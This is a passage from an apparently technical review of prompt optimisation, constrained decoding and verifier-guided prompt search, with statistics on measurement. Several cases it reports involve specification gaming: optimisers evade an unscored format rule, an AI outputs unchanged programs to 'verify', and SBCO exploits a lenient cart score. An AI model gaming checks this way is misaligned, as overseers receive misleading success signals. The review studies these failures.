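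The results for the other cases are mixed. On MATH, the lenient parser found correct answers in 47.5% of Qwen's outputs under the short prompt, compared with 34.3% for the optimised prompts. For Gemma, it found them in only 32.0%, compared with 40.2% for the optimised prompts. With Llama on GSM8K, the optimised prompts scored 84.2%, while the lenient parser found correct answers in 76.9% of outputs without a system prompt. Prompt search seems to have improved more than the format in the Gemma and Llama cases.

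Repair works best when the output contains everything the program needs. The courier company could discard any text before the first brace and after the last one, which would remove code fences and friendly sentences. But code can't supply a missing delivery time, and cutting a 61-word summary to 50 words might remove the part about the damaged box. Repair can also hide a problem. If the model writes a JSON object with a mistake and then a corrected one, a parser that takes the first object will use the wrong version.

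### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors as the model generates text. The developer supplies a grammar (a set of rules for which character sequences are valid) or a schema that software converts into a grammar.

1. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next.
2. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is known as masking.
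4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token and returns to step 1.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write steps 3 and 4 as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, if $P(s_t)$ is the model's probability for token $s_t$ and $V_C$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C} P(s)$$

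The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the token is permitted and 0 otherwise. Suppose the courier company's schema allows only the statuses "delivered", "returned" and "lost", and the model is summarising the record of a parcel left with a neighbour. If each word is one token, the probabilities might change like this.

| Next word | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.50 | 0 |
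| delivered | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| returned | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| lost | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Every finished output fits the grammar, but JSON cut off at the length limit may lack its closing brace. A grammar can ban an exact name, but it can't enforce a rule about meaning, such as a requirement to mention any damage. To enforce a grammar, the developer needs control over how the model picks tokens, so users of a commercial model depend on its owner to offer the feature.

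In the example, masking doubles the probability of the correct status, from 0.30 to 0.60. Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits the correct answer $y^*$, then

$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. Masking therefore can't make the correct answer less likely under those conditions.

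However, masking also doubles the probability of a wrong but valid status, from 0.20 to 0.40. Without masking, a schema validator would reject the half of the outputs that contain the word "left", and the company could ask a person to look at those records. With masking, every output passes the validator, so the company gets no warning about the wrong ones.

### Why constrained decoding did badly in the AloLab study

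Galeone and colleagues also tried constrained decoding on GSM8K. The three small models produced correct, valid outputs 15.3% to 52.5% of the time without a system prompt, and 19.6% to 46.9% of the time with a task prompt. Constrained responses took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as responses with no system prompt and no constraint.

These runs were a poor test of the method because neither setup included instructions about the format or a description of the fields, and the mask blocked the ordinary prose the models would otherwise have written. With Gemma, 52.4% of the outputs without a system prompt were exact duplicates, which suggests that the outputs often did not depend on the question. If the grammar enforced only JSON syntax, as the study's description suggests, an output could be valid JSON and still lack the required fields.

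Nguyen and colleagues tested the same JSON instructions with and without constraints on the same dataset. Constraints raised Gemma 2 9B from 0% to 86.7% and Llama 3 8B from 42.1% to 71.8%. They also limited the answer to a non-negative integer, which turned answers such as "28.00" into the expected "28". The parser counted fenced JSON as a failure, so Gemma's 0% baseline exaggerates the benefit, as in the AloLab study.

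For Gemma on GSM8K, the three remedies score similarly, with 88.4% for the lenient parser, 87.4% for the optimised prompts and 86.7% for constrained decoding with proper instructions. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so the order means little. A developer with this problem could reasonably choose whichever remedy is easiest to set up.

### Does a strict format make answers worse?

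A strict format can reduce accuracy even when every output is valid. The instruction to use the format may contribute to this, as may the decoding mask that blocks invalid tokens. Recent measurements conflict on which matters more.

*The Format Tax* (2026) compares the same instructions with and without a grammar. The grammar raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-form answers scored 61.5%, so the instructions caused most of the loss. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Across three models, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing JSON with a grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

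Model size doesn't reliably predict the effect either. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of data formats, constrained decoding raised one weak model from 0% to 75%, while the very large Hermes 4 405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. There may often be no effect, since *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found none in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Differences in software could explain some of the disagreement. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out that the JSON Schema standard does not define where spaces and line breaks may go. Models are sensitive to such details, so two libraries can give different outputs for the same schema. The slowdown that Galeone and colleagues measured is also specific to their setup, because the work needed to find the permitted tokens at each step depends on the software and the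 complexity of the grammar.

Where reasoning takes place in the output can matter much more than the mask. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when constrained decoding forced its reasoning into a JSON field, and 71.0% when it could reason freely first and the constraint applied only to the final answer. In that second setup, limiting the answer to exactly four letters accounted for 17.4 points. For example, given the names Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, a model listed the right letters but wrote "aaday" without the limit and "aady" with it.

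The proof that masking can't hurt assumes that the reasoning is fixed. It doesn't cover the 2.0% result, because a grammar that forces the output to begin with a brace changes the reasoning.

### When the score ignores the format

An optimiser may break a required format to gain the benefit of free reasoning. Han and Kim (2026) found this with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the optimiser model. They fixed their hypotheses and checks before the main runs. On the HotpotQA question-answering set, the starting prompt asked for only a single JSON object. The scoring used a lenient parser and checked only whether the answer matched the expected text.

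Accuracy rose from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%. The optimised prompts still contained the format rule, but they led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON. Outputs were limited to 200 tokens, and 14% to 47% of them reached that limit before any answer appeared. A developer who looked only at the accuracy score would not have known this. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every output contained a readable answer and accuracy rose further.

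The cut-off outputs also distorted the violation counts. Han and Kim checked whether answers cited real sources and counted many more violations with the optimised prompts, but 98.4% of the new violations came from outputs with no readable JSON, which automatically failed every content check. The courier company's violation rate would have the same flaw if one unreadable summary counted as three failures.

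In a second set of runs, any output that broke a requirement scored zero, and the optimiser model received a description of the violation. The results below are for HotpotQA with the 200-token limit. Strict JSON means the output contains only the required object.

| Optimiser | Strict JSON, accuracy score only | Strict JSON, violations included | Accuracy, accuracy score only | Accuracy, violations included |
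|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 19.2% | 73.7% | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| TextGrad | 63.6% | 78.4% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| MIPROv2 | 32.7% | 9.5% | 40.6% | 18.6% |

GEPA and TextGrad produced far more valid outputs but noticeably reduced accuracy. Accuracy remained lower when Han and Kim raised the token limit, probably because the model wrote out less of its reasoning, although they did not test this directly. AloLab's format includes a `reasoning` field, which gives the model room to reason inside the JSON object. Adding a similar field and having the receiving program ignore it might be the easiest way to avoid the trade-off.

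MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt every time. That prompt broke the format rule on over 90% of outputs, so its score was close to zero under the new rule. Han and Kim did not establish why the search failed, but the all-or-nothing score gave it very little information for comparing prompts. Each optimiser also had only 500 rollouts and tested at most ten prompts per run, so a larger search might find a better compromise.

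The third dataset was IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. The starting prompt already scored 90.8%, and no optimiser changed the average by more than a point. PrefPO, another optimiser, was tested on a harder subset of IFEval.

### Checking each output and trying again

A developer can also run the checker on each output in daily use and request a new output whenever one fails. An early example is DSPy Assertions, which Singhvi and colleagues added to the DSPy framework in 2023. The developer writes a check in code and an error message. When an output fails, DSPy adds the failed output and the message to the prompt and runs that step again, up to a set number of times. If the last attempt also fails, an "assertion" stops the program, while a "suggestion" records the failure and lets the program continue.

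How well this works depends on which outputs fail. Let $q_x$ be the probability that an output for input $x$ fails the check. If the attempts are independent, the share of inputs that still fail after $n$ tries is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[q_x^{\,n}\big]$$

Suppose 10% of the courier company's summaries fail. If every record has the same 10% chance of failing on each try, only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, will still fail after three tries, and each record will take an average of 1.11 runs. If the same 10% of records always fail, perhaps because they describe too many delivery attempts to fit in 50 words, 10% will still fail after three tries, and the average will be 1.2 runs. The company can tell these cases apart by running the same 50 records several times and seeing whether the same ones keep failing.

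Plain retries also rarely help when the model always picks its most likely token, because it will usually produce the same output again. Adding an error message changes the prompt, so it can help then. It can also help with records that always fail, if the model can fix the problem described in the message.

Retrying doesn't remove violations that the checker misses. The faulty name check described earlier misses 45% of leaks. If 10% of first attempts contain the name, 927 out of 1,000 will pass the check, and 45 of those will contain the name. If the company keeps retrying until every summary passes, about 5% of the final summaries will still reveal a name.

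Prompt search reduces the number of retries needed. If failures are independent, a prompt with an all-pass rate of 40% needs an average of 2.5 runs for each accepted summary, while one with a rate of 90% needs only 1.1. The search therefore saves more computation than it uses if the company has enough records to process.

### Rewriting only the constraints

Most optimisers rewrite the whole prompt, but Purpura and colleagues edited only a list of constraints and left the task description unchanged. Their system scores each constraint separately. They used 500 requests from InfoBench, a benchmark that breaks each request into yes-or-no questions about the answer. A language model turned each question into an instruction. For example, a question about whether the text is appealing as a title became an instruction to make it so.

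In each round, the system generates three answers to a request. Llama 3.3 70B judges the answers and proposes three edits to the list of constraints. It can reword, split, merge or reorder them. The search stops when the score is perfect, after two rounds without improvement, or after five rounds in total.

The largest gain came before any optimisation, from adding the list of constraints to the prompt. This raised average compliance from 81.9% to 91.6% with Mixtral-8x7B and from 82.6% to 91.5% with Llama 3.1 8B. The list restated the judge's questions, so the models received the marking criteria with the task. That makes the gain less surprising, but a developer who knows the constraints in advance can do the same. This takes almost no effort and is worth trying before a search.

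Editing the list added another 5.4 points with Mixtral and 4.6 with Llama, but these smaller gains are much less certain. The system keeps the highest-scoring version and returns the original list if nothing beats it, so the measured change can never be negative. The highest score is also partly luck. Successful searches lasted 2.4 rounds on average, or about seven versions of the list. If seven equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best would score about 5 points above average. Scoring new answers generated with the final lists would show how much of the gain was real.

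The judge is another source of doubt. It agreed with two human reviewers 81% and 79% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 96% of the time.

### One prompt for using and protecting private information

Some pairs of requirements are difficult to satisfy together. *TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use private information for a task without revealing it to someone who asks. Its benchmark has 500 cases based on documents such as passports, payslips and contracts. In each case, the model receives two separate requests. One requires it to call a software tool with a private value, such as a passport number, and the other asks for that value. Fixed rules check whether the tool call is correct and whether the second answer contains the private value. The privacy score is the share of cases in which the second answer does not contain it.

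Under a prompt with no privacy rule, every model that completed more than 60% of the tasks scored below 27% on privacy. GPT-5, for example, scored 72.2% on tasks and 12.8% on privacy. These figures mainly show that models answer questions about a document unless a developer tells them not to. Moon and colleagues then tried four hand-written privacy rules. Stricter rules raised the privacy score but made the models worse at the tasks.

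They also used TextGrad to optimise a single prompt for both task performance and privacy with Claude and Qwen3-VL models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the revisions, using 18 examples for training and 18 for validation. Each revision had to keep the prompt under 200 words, and the program undid any change that lowered the average of the task and privacy scores. The optimised prompts gave roughly the same trade-off as the hand-written ones. Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better than the earlier trade-off would suggest, but its privacy score stayed below 50%.

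The search was small, and its validation check was weak. With 18 validation examples, a single changed output moves the average of the task and privacy scores by 2.8 points. The average can also rise when one score falls, so a revision that cut the task score from 70% to 40% and raised the privacy score from 10% to 50% would count as an improvement. This search failed to find a good prompt, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

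Moon and colleagues argue that no prompt can fully solve the problem. They assume that at each of the $N$ steps of an attack, the probability that the model starts to leak the value is greater than some fixed number $\epsilon$. Then

$$P(\text{leak}) \;\ge\; 1 - (1-\epsilon)^N$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the probability is at least 63%, and it approaches 100% as the attack gets longer. The stated justification for the assumption is that language models give every token a probability above zero, but those probabilities may have no fixed minimum above zero. If the risk were 1% at the first step and halved at each later step, the total would never exceed 2%. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to expect a prompt to prevent every leak, but it can't explain why so many models revealed the value after one direct question.

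The proposed alternative keeps the private values away from the model. A program replaces each value with a label, the model uses the label in its tool call, and the tool looks up the real value. When the program had the exact locations of the private values, privacy scores were at least 90% for every model tested, with little change in task accuracy. Scores were lower when software had to find the values in an image.

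The courier company already knows each customer's name, so a program can replace "Maria Keller" with "the customer" before the record reaches the model. Misspelled names could still get through, but the company would no longer depend on the prompt to keep correctly spelled names out of its summaries.

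## Experiments with model checkers and program verifiers

Several research groups have used verdicts from model checkers and program verifiers to guide prompt search, and the gains range from none to very large.

### Reading a rule about time

The robot-planning system LAD-VF uses rules such as $\mathbf{G}\,(\text{Pedestrian} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,(\text{Action} = \text{Stop}))$, under which the robot must eventually stop whenever it detects a pedestrian. A rule like this describes a path, which is a sequence of moments. Suppose a robot goes through these four:

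| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | no | yes | no | no |
| Action | forward | forward | stop | forward |

The arrow means "if ... then", and an if-then statement holds automatically when its "if" part is false. Only moment 2 has a pedestrian, so only moment 2 can break the rule. $\mathbf{F}$ requires the robot to stop at moment 2 or later, and it stops at moment 3. The if-then statement therefore holds at every moment, as $\mathbf{G}$ requires. Without $\mathbf{F}$, the robot would have to stop at the same moment the pedestrian appears, and this path would break the rule.

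A plan allows many paths because the traffic around the robot can change in different ways. The plan satisfies the rule only if every path does.

### How a model checker covers every path

Some of these paths never end, but a model checker can still cover them all because the number of states is finite. Suppose the robot's plan is to stop if there is a pedestrian and the light is not green, and to move forward otherwise. Each state records whether a pedestrian is present, whether the light is green and whether the robot is stopping or moving, which gives eight states. The pedestrian and the light can each change freely, but together they determine the robot's next action, so every state has four possible successors.

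A path breaks the rule if it reaches a pedestrian and then continues forever without a stop. An endless path through a finite number of states must eventually repeat one. The checker can therefore ignore every state in which the robot is stopping and search the rest for a loop reachable from a state with a pedestrian. It finds one here, because the state "pedestrian, green light, moving forward" can follow itself. The counterexample is a robot that keeps driving at a pedestrian while the light stays green.

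If the plan instead stops for any pedestrian, every state with a pedestrian leads to a stop, so no such loop exists and the rule holds on every path.

LAD-VF's traffic model has seven yes-or-no facts and four actions, which makes $2^7 \times 4 = 512$ states. A computer can search that many easily, but each additional fact doubles the number. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, found that none of the studies it covers applied model checking to realistic long tasks, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions.

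### The LAD-VF loop

Yang and colleagues built LAD-VF to improve the prompts that produce such plans. One search goes as follows.

1. A person supplies a task, such as "turn left at the intersection", a file describing the surroundings in the language of the model checker NuSMV, and a set of rules.
2. GPT-4o, the task model, writes a plan in words, by default one step at a time. A second prompt has it convert the steps into NuSMV code.
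3. NuSMV checks the plan against each rule and returns "satisfied" or "violated".
4. The program divides the number of violated rules by the total. If a plan violates 3 of 15 rules, the loss is $3/15 = 0.2$.
5. The AdalFlow library passes this result back past the checker as textual feedback, and the optimiser model writes a new prompt.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5. Yang and colleagues revised the prompt ten times, using 20 plans for each revision.

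The loss is the violation rate for one plan. As described, the method does not pass NuSMV's counterexamples to the optimiser model, although they would show exactly how a plan fails.

The published prompts show what the search changed. The first prompt gives five traffic rules in plain English but lists only three facts that the plan can use: whether there is a pedestrian, an oncoming car or a stop sign. Three of the five rules depend on other facts, such as the colour of the traffic light. The final prompt lists all the facts and replaces the rules with a sequence of checks, such as "Check if Green_Traffic_Light is true", each followed by what to do. Some of the improvement probably came from adding the missing facts, which a person could have done by hand.

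### What LAD-VF achieved

The safety score is one minus the violation rate. On test tasks, the average scores were as follows.

| Method | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt | 0.013 |
| TextGrad | 0.683 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.800 |
| LAD-VF | 0.860 |
| LAD-VF with worked examples | 0.950 |
| Fine-tuning on verifier feedback | 0.978 |

The comparison with TextGrad is uneven because the TextGrad plans came from a two-stage procedure and the LAD-VF plans from a step-by-step one. With the step-by-step procedure, TextGrad scored 0.650. TextGrad's best score was 0.775, compared with LAD-VF's 0.805, when the model wrote the whole plan in one request. AdalFlow's record of the order of feedback seems to matter most when the model builds a plan in many steps.

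The score of 0.013 is suspiciously low. One of the 15 rules requires only that the robot's action be one of the four available, so any plan that NuSMV can read should satisfy it. If the test used all 15 rules, every readable plan would score at least 0.067, so most of the plans must have failed for another reason, such as invalid code. The low score is therefore weak evidence that language models do not follow rules they have been given.

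Fine-tuning on verifier feedback starts the same way as LAD-VF, with a model writing plans and a checker testing them. The program then ranks the plans by how many rules each satisfies and trains the model's weights with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely. Fine-tuning scored 0.978 and LAD-VF scored 0.860. These scores correspond to violation rates of 0.022 and 0.140, so LAD-VF's plans broke rules about six times as often, although Yang and colleagues describe the two approaches as comparable. They also report that LAD-VF needed less than half as many samples. Adding worked examples to LAD-VF reduced its violation rate to 0.050, which makes the combination a reasonable choice for a developer who can't train the model.

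Yang and colleagues also varied the number of rules and the number of propositions, which are basic statements such as "there is a pedestrian" or "the robot turns left". The default was three rules and five propositions.

| Setting | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.317 | 0.860 |
| 5 rules | 0.350 | 0.668 |
| 10 rules | 0.365 | 0.710 |
| 8 propositions | 0.216 | 0.759 |
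| 11 propositions | 0.130 | 0.707 |

The search helped in every setting, but the final scores were clearly lower on the harder problems. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3 as the optimiser raised the default score only from 0.860 to 0.865.

### Doubts about the LAD-VF scores

According to its description, the experiment uses 15 rules, but the default setting has three rules and the same test score as the main result, 0.860. The main result therefore probably comes from three rules, and no table clearly gives a result for all 15. The abstract reports an improvement "from 60% to over 90%", but the only LAD-VF score above 0.90 in the tables is the one with worked examples. The only 0.60 is a baseline score for a robot arm in a later test.

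With three rules and a violation rate of 0.14, the share of plans that obeyed every rule could be anywhere from 58% to 86%, so a safety score of 0.860 does not mean that 86% of plans were safe. With ten rules and a violation rate of 0.29, that share could be anywhere from zero to 71%.

One plan published by Yang and colleagues seems to break two of the rules, although they report that it satisfies all of them after optimisation. Its first instruction is to turn left if the road is clear and either there is no stop sign or one of the lights is green. If there is a stop sign and the light stays green while the road stays clear, the robot keeps turning left and never stops, which breaks the rule that it must eventually stop at a stop sign. If there is no stop sign and a car approaches from the left while the light is red, a later instruction moves the robot forward, which breaks the rule against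 moving forward without a green light.

The printed version omits the code for the surroundings, and that code might rule these situations out. In the corresponding "before" example, however, the lights and cars change freely. A reader would need the complete file to rely on the proof.

### Moving the prompt to other robots

Yang and colleagues then used the optimised prompt's format for a wheeled robot on roads, an indoor delivery robot and a robot arm, with 20 tasks for each.

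| Method | Road robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Worked examples | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on verifier feedback | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| LAD-VF | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

LAD-VF kept most of its score on the new robots, while the fine-tuned model lost much more. But these tests were easy and small, with two rules for the indoor robot and one for the arm. With one rule and 20 plans, the arm scores of 0.85 and 0.75 correspond to 17 and 15 successful plans.

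The prompt also needed new content for each robot. In the published road example, the only rule is that the robot must stop for pedestrians, and the adapted prompt includes the instruction "Check if there is a Pedestrian" and an order to stop if there is one. Whoever adapted the prompt had in effect already solved the problem. The result is better evidence for reusing the format, a list of checks with an action for each, than for reusing an optimised prompt unchanged.

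### Prompts for writing specifications

*VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026), the first version of the study that introduced Spec-Harness, used GEPA to improve prompts for writing Java specifications. GPT-4o was both the task model and the optimiser model. GEPA received the graded score described earlier and descriptions of the errors.

The experiments started from a prompt without examples and two prompts with examples. One of the latter asked the model to solve easier subproblems first, and the other asked it to reason in steps. GEPA used 100 Java methods from the FormalBench benchmark for training and 50 for validation. The test set was the remaining FormalBench methods (512 by the stated split, although the percentages fit 511) and 118 methods from the easier SpecGenBench. The table gives the percentage of specifications that the verifier OpenJML accepted.

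| Starting prompt | SpecGenBench, before | SpecGenBench, after | FormalBench, before | FormalBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 39.8 | 46.6 | 17.8 | 18.6 |
| Examples, easier subproblems first | 45.7 | 45.7 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| Examples, reasoning in steps | 44.1 | 46.6 | 19.2 | 19.8 |

The largest gain was eight more specifications out of 118. On FormalBench, it was four out of 511, which could easily be chance. In the revised version of the study, Misu and colleagues conclude that no optimised prompt led to more verified specifications than the best starting prompt. The search compensated for a weak prompt but did little for prompts that already had good examples.

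### Why a verified specification can say too little

OpenJML checks whether a program meets its specification. The less a specification requires, the fewer ways a program can violate it, and any program will verify against a specification that requires nothing.

Spec-Harness therefore tests the specification against particular results. At the courier company's rate of 5 euros plus 2 euros per kilogram, the correct fee for a 10 kg parcel is 25 euros. The specification should accept 25 and reject altered values such as 24 and 26. A specification that requires only "at least 5 euros" accepts all three, while one that states the full formula accepts only the correct fee. Leaving aside undecided cases, Misu and colleagues calculate two scores for each postcondition:

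$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{correct results accepted}}{\text{correct results tested}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{altered results rejected}}{\text{altered results tested}}$$

Both scores are necessary. A specification that accepts everything has perfect correctness, and one that rejects everything has perfect completeness.

They applied this test to 14,934 specifications that six language models and two older tools had generated and OpenJML had accepted. About 65% scored at least 0.75 for correctness and 40% for completeness, but only 35.6% reached 0.75 on both. Another 25.7% scored zero on every measure because they had no postcondition or the model had changed the program.

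In the most extreme case, one combination of prompt and model "verified" 38.5% of FormalBench, but all 255 accepted outputs were the original program with no specification added. GEPA's graded score would apparently give such outputs full marks unless a separate check excluded them. The score distinguishes well between kinds of failure, but it treats all verified specifications as equally good.

Misu and colleagues gave the Spec-Harness scores to three coding agents rather than rerunning GEPA with Spec-Harness as the score. The agents could revise each specification before submitting it, and the final specifications were scored on test cases the agents had not seen. The share of tasks with a verified specification that scored at least 0.75 on both measures rose for every agent on both benchmarks. For OpenAI's Codex, it rose from 60% to 75% on SpecGenBench and from 25% to 41% on a 120-task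 sample of FormalBench. Three of the six gains were statistically significant.

Although the new feedback was a better signal, it lowered the share of FormalBench tasks that Anthropic's Claude Code verified from 68% to 45%, because stronger specifications are harder to prove. A developer who judged the change by verification rate alone would have rejected it.

### Prompts for writing proofs

In other experiments, a model has to prove a given statement, so it can't gain by weakening the statement. But a correct program can still fail to verify, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. To prove something about a loop, Dafny often needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Without a strong enough invariant, Dafny rejects the program even when both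 the code and its specification are right.

In *RocqSmith*, Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2026) tested prompt optimisers on Rocq, a proof assistant. Users build proofs from commands called tactics, each of which reduces the current goal to simpler ones, and Rocq checks every step. The optimisers learned from 60 theorems. The task model, GPT-4.1, had at most 20 tool calls for each of the 150 other theorems in the test set.

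| Method | Theorems proved | Optimisation time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 19% | none |
| GEPA | 17% | 32 hours |
| Up to four successful runs added as examples | 40% | 45 minutes |
| MIPROv2 | 43% | 12 hours |
| SIMBA (random search over prompt changes) | 43% | 14 hours |
| Agent designed by hand | 53% | not applicable |

Kozyrev and colleagues suggest that most of the gains from MIPROv2 and SIMBA came from including successful runs as examples. This is likely because a Rocq proof needs exact commands, which an example can show more easily than a general instruction can. GEPA's two-point loss is about three theorems, so it is stronger evidence that GEPA didn't help than that it did harm.

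Examples did not help in an experiment with much longer files. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, optimised an agent that writes proofs for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The tasks came from five real software projects and averaged 947 lines. The reported percentages correspond to 106 test tasks. The expert-designed starting agent solved 45. Adding examples reduced this to 42, while GEPA raised it to 50 and their method, STRACE, to 62.

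STRACE reduces what the optimiser model has to read. A language model first reads the agent's source code and maps which components depend on which. A program then groups failed runs by their pattern of errors and selects a few from each group. For each selected run, STRACE works backward from the visible error and discards any step that could not have influenced it. The optimiser model identifies the component where the problem began and adds general rules to that component's prompt. In this experiment, selecting the evidence seems to have helped more than GEPA's approach of reading the verifier's messages, though Chang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves.

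An optimiser can also skip the formal checker when deciding whether to continue. *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a mathematical proof for Lean, another proof assistant, and can use GEPA on the theorem at hand. An LLM judge, explicitly instructed not to run Lean, decides whether another GEPA round is worthwhile. A mistake by this judge could waste a round or end the search too early, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof.

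### Learning the checkers

All of these experiments used checkers built by people, whereas *SBCO* (Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used checkers written by a language model. SBCO (Self-supervised Block Coordinate Optimizer) works on travel plans and shopping carts with explicit constraints, such as a budget or a minimum hotel rating, and alternates between two stages.

1. The base agent produces plans, and the benchmark's own scoring program reports which constraints each plan breaks. For each constraint, a language model writes a short program that tries to reproduce these verdicts and revises it in response to its mistakes.
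2. SBCO keeps the accepted checkers fixed and improves the agent's prompt and the code that repairs failed plans.

To be accepted, a checker must have a precision of at least 0.80 and a recall of at least 0.55. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real violations that it catches. With a miss rate $m$, a false-alarm rate $f$ and a true violation rate $v$,

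$$\text{recall} = 1-m, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{v(1-m)}{v(1-m) + (1-v)f}$$

With the error rates given earlier, the courier company's faulty name check has a recall of 0.55 and a precision of $0.055/0.073$, or about 0.75, so it would narrowly fail. The thresholds are looser for missed violations than for false alarms, which makes sense when an alarm triggers a repair that could damage a good plan. For travel, the learned repair code was stricter still, ignoring alarms from any checker with a precision below 0.98.

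SBCO learned perfect checkers for the travel budget and for finding the cheapest direct train. It failed completely to learn one for whether a restaurant was the closest to an attraction, because the data had no field for the distance between them. Kulkarni and colleagues report that 86% of the improvement came from constraints with reliable checkers.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the task model, the average travel score rose from 76 to 84, but the share of tasks with a completely correct plan rose only from 28% to 30%. On shopping, the average score rose from 83 to 94 and the share of correct carts from 50% to 79%. A competing method that rewrites the agent's code scored 83 on travel and 91 on shopping, and generated about four to five times as many plans during its search. SBCO's scores cover the training and validation tasks, with no separate test set, but the two groups had similar scores, which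 is somewhat reassuring.

SBCO also exploited a weakness in the shopping score, which does not penalise unwanted items. Its repair code adds missing products to the cart and never removes any.

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) also learns checkers from their mistakes. A language model reads examples of false alarms and missed errors, then rewrites a small set of Python checks, with instructions to replace weak checks rather than keep adding new ones. Unlike NuSMV or Verus, learned checkers offer no proof, and their reliability is measured on a sample.

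### A proof for a plan and a rate for a prompt

When NuSMV accepts a plan $a$, it has proved a statement about that plan:

$$W \parallel a \models \varphi$$

Here $W$ is the model of the surroundings, and the formula means that every path of the plan within $W$ obeys the rule $\varphi$. A prompt $p$ produces a different plan for each task $x$, so the corresponding quantity for a prompt is a probability:

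$$r(p) = \Pr\big[\,W \parallel M(p,x) \models \varphi\,\big]$$

where $M(p,x)$ is the plan that the task model writes. Nobody has proved a value for $r(p)$ in any of these experiments. Researchers estimate it from a sample, and the usual sampling error applies even though each verdict is a proof. If 20 out of 20 independent test plans pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$.

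The proof for a single plan is only as good as $W$. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of research in which language models write such models, describes one study whose researchers corrected the generated models by hand before checking them. Without that step, the checker could prove a rule that fails on the road because the language model left out a possible event, such as a car arriving from the left. LAD-VF reduces this risk by having a person supply the model of the surroundings, so the language model writes only the robot's actions.

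A measured rate also depends on the checker's version. *KVerus* (2026) reports that AutoVerus, an earlier system for writing Verus proofs, solved 234 benchmark tasks with the March 2025 release of Verus but only 178 with the August 2025 release. The KVerus system, which looks up information for the current release, solved 254 and 251. *ExVerus* (2026) found a similar drop for AutoVerus between two other releases. It attributes the drop to newer releases requiring more rigorous proofs and to AutoVerus's prompts, which describe how to fix error messages from an older release. An optimised prompt that includes a checker's error messages could become outdated in the same way.

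If a developer checks every plan before the robot carries it out, and retries after a failure, safety no longer depends on how often plans pass. But the system needs a safe fallback for when none does. *SEVerA* (2026) includes one in an agent that adds proof annotations to Dafny programs. Each call to the language model has a contract requiring that the original program remain unchanged. The system tries up to five outputs, adding an explanation after each rejection, and uses the fallback if none complies. With one of the agent's prompts, this happened 5.1% of the time on a set of Dafny problems. The contract holds however bad the prompt is, but it covers only changes to the program, so the annotations may still fail to verify.

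## Whether a measured gain is real and lasts

Most of the gains described so far are differences between scores on a few hundred examples, and many come from a single run. Part of such a difference may be luck. The rest may disappear when someone rewords the prompt, the inputs change or the model's owner releases a new version.

### How picking the highest score inflates it

Suppose the courier company tests 20 candidate prompts on 100 delivery records each, and all 20 have a true all-pass rate of 80%. The measured rates will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 points. When $K$ candidates share the same true rate $r$, and the errors in their scores on $n$ records are independent, the highest measured rate is on average about

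$$r + \kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average highest value among $K$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws it is about 1.87, so the formula gives 87.5% (an exact calculation gives 87.2%). The company would see a gain of about seven points, but the winning prompt would still pass only 80% of the time on new records.

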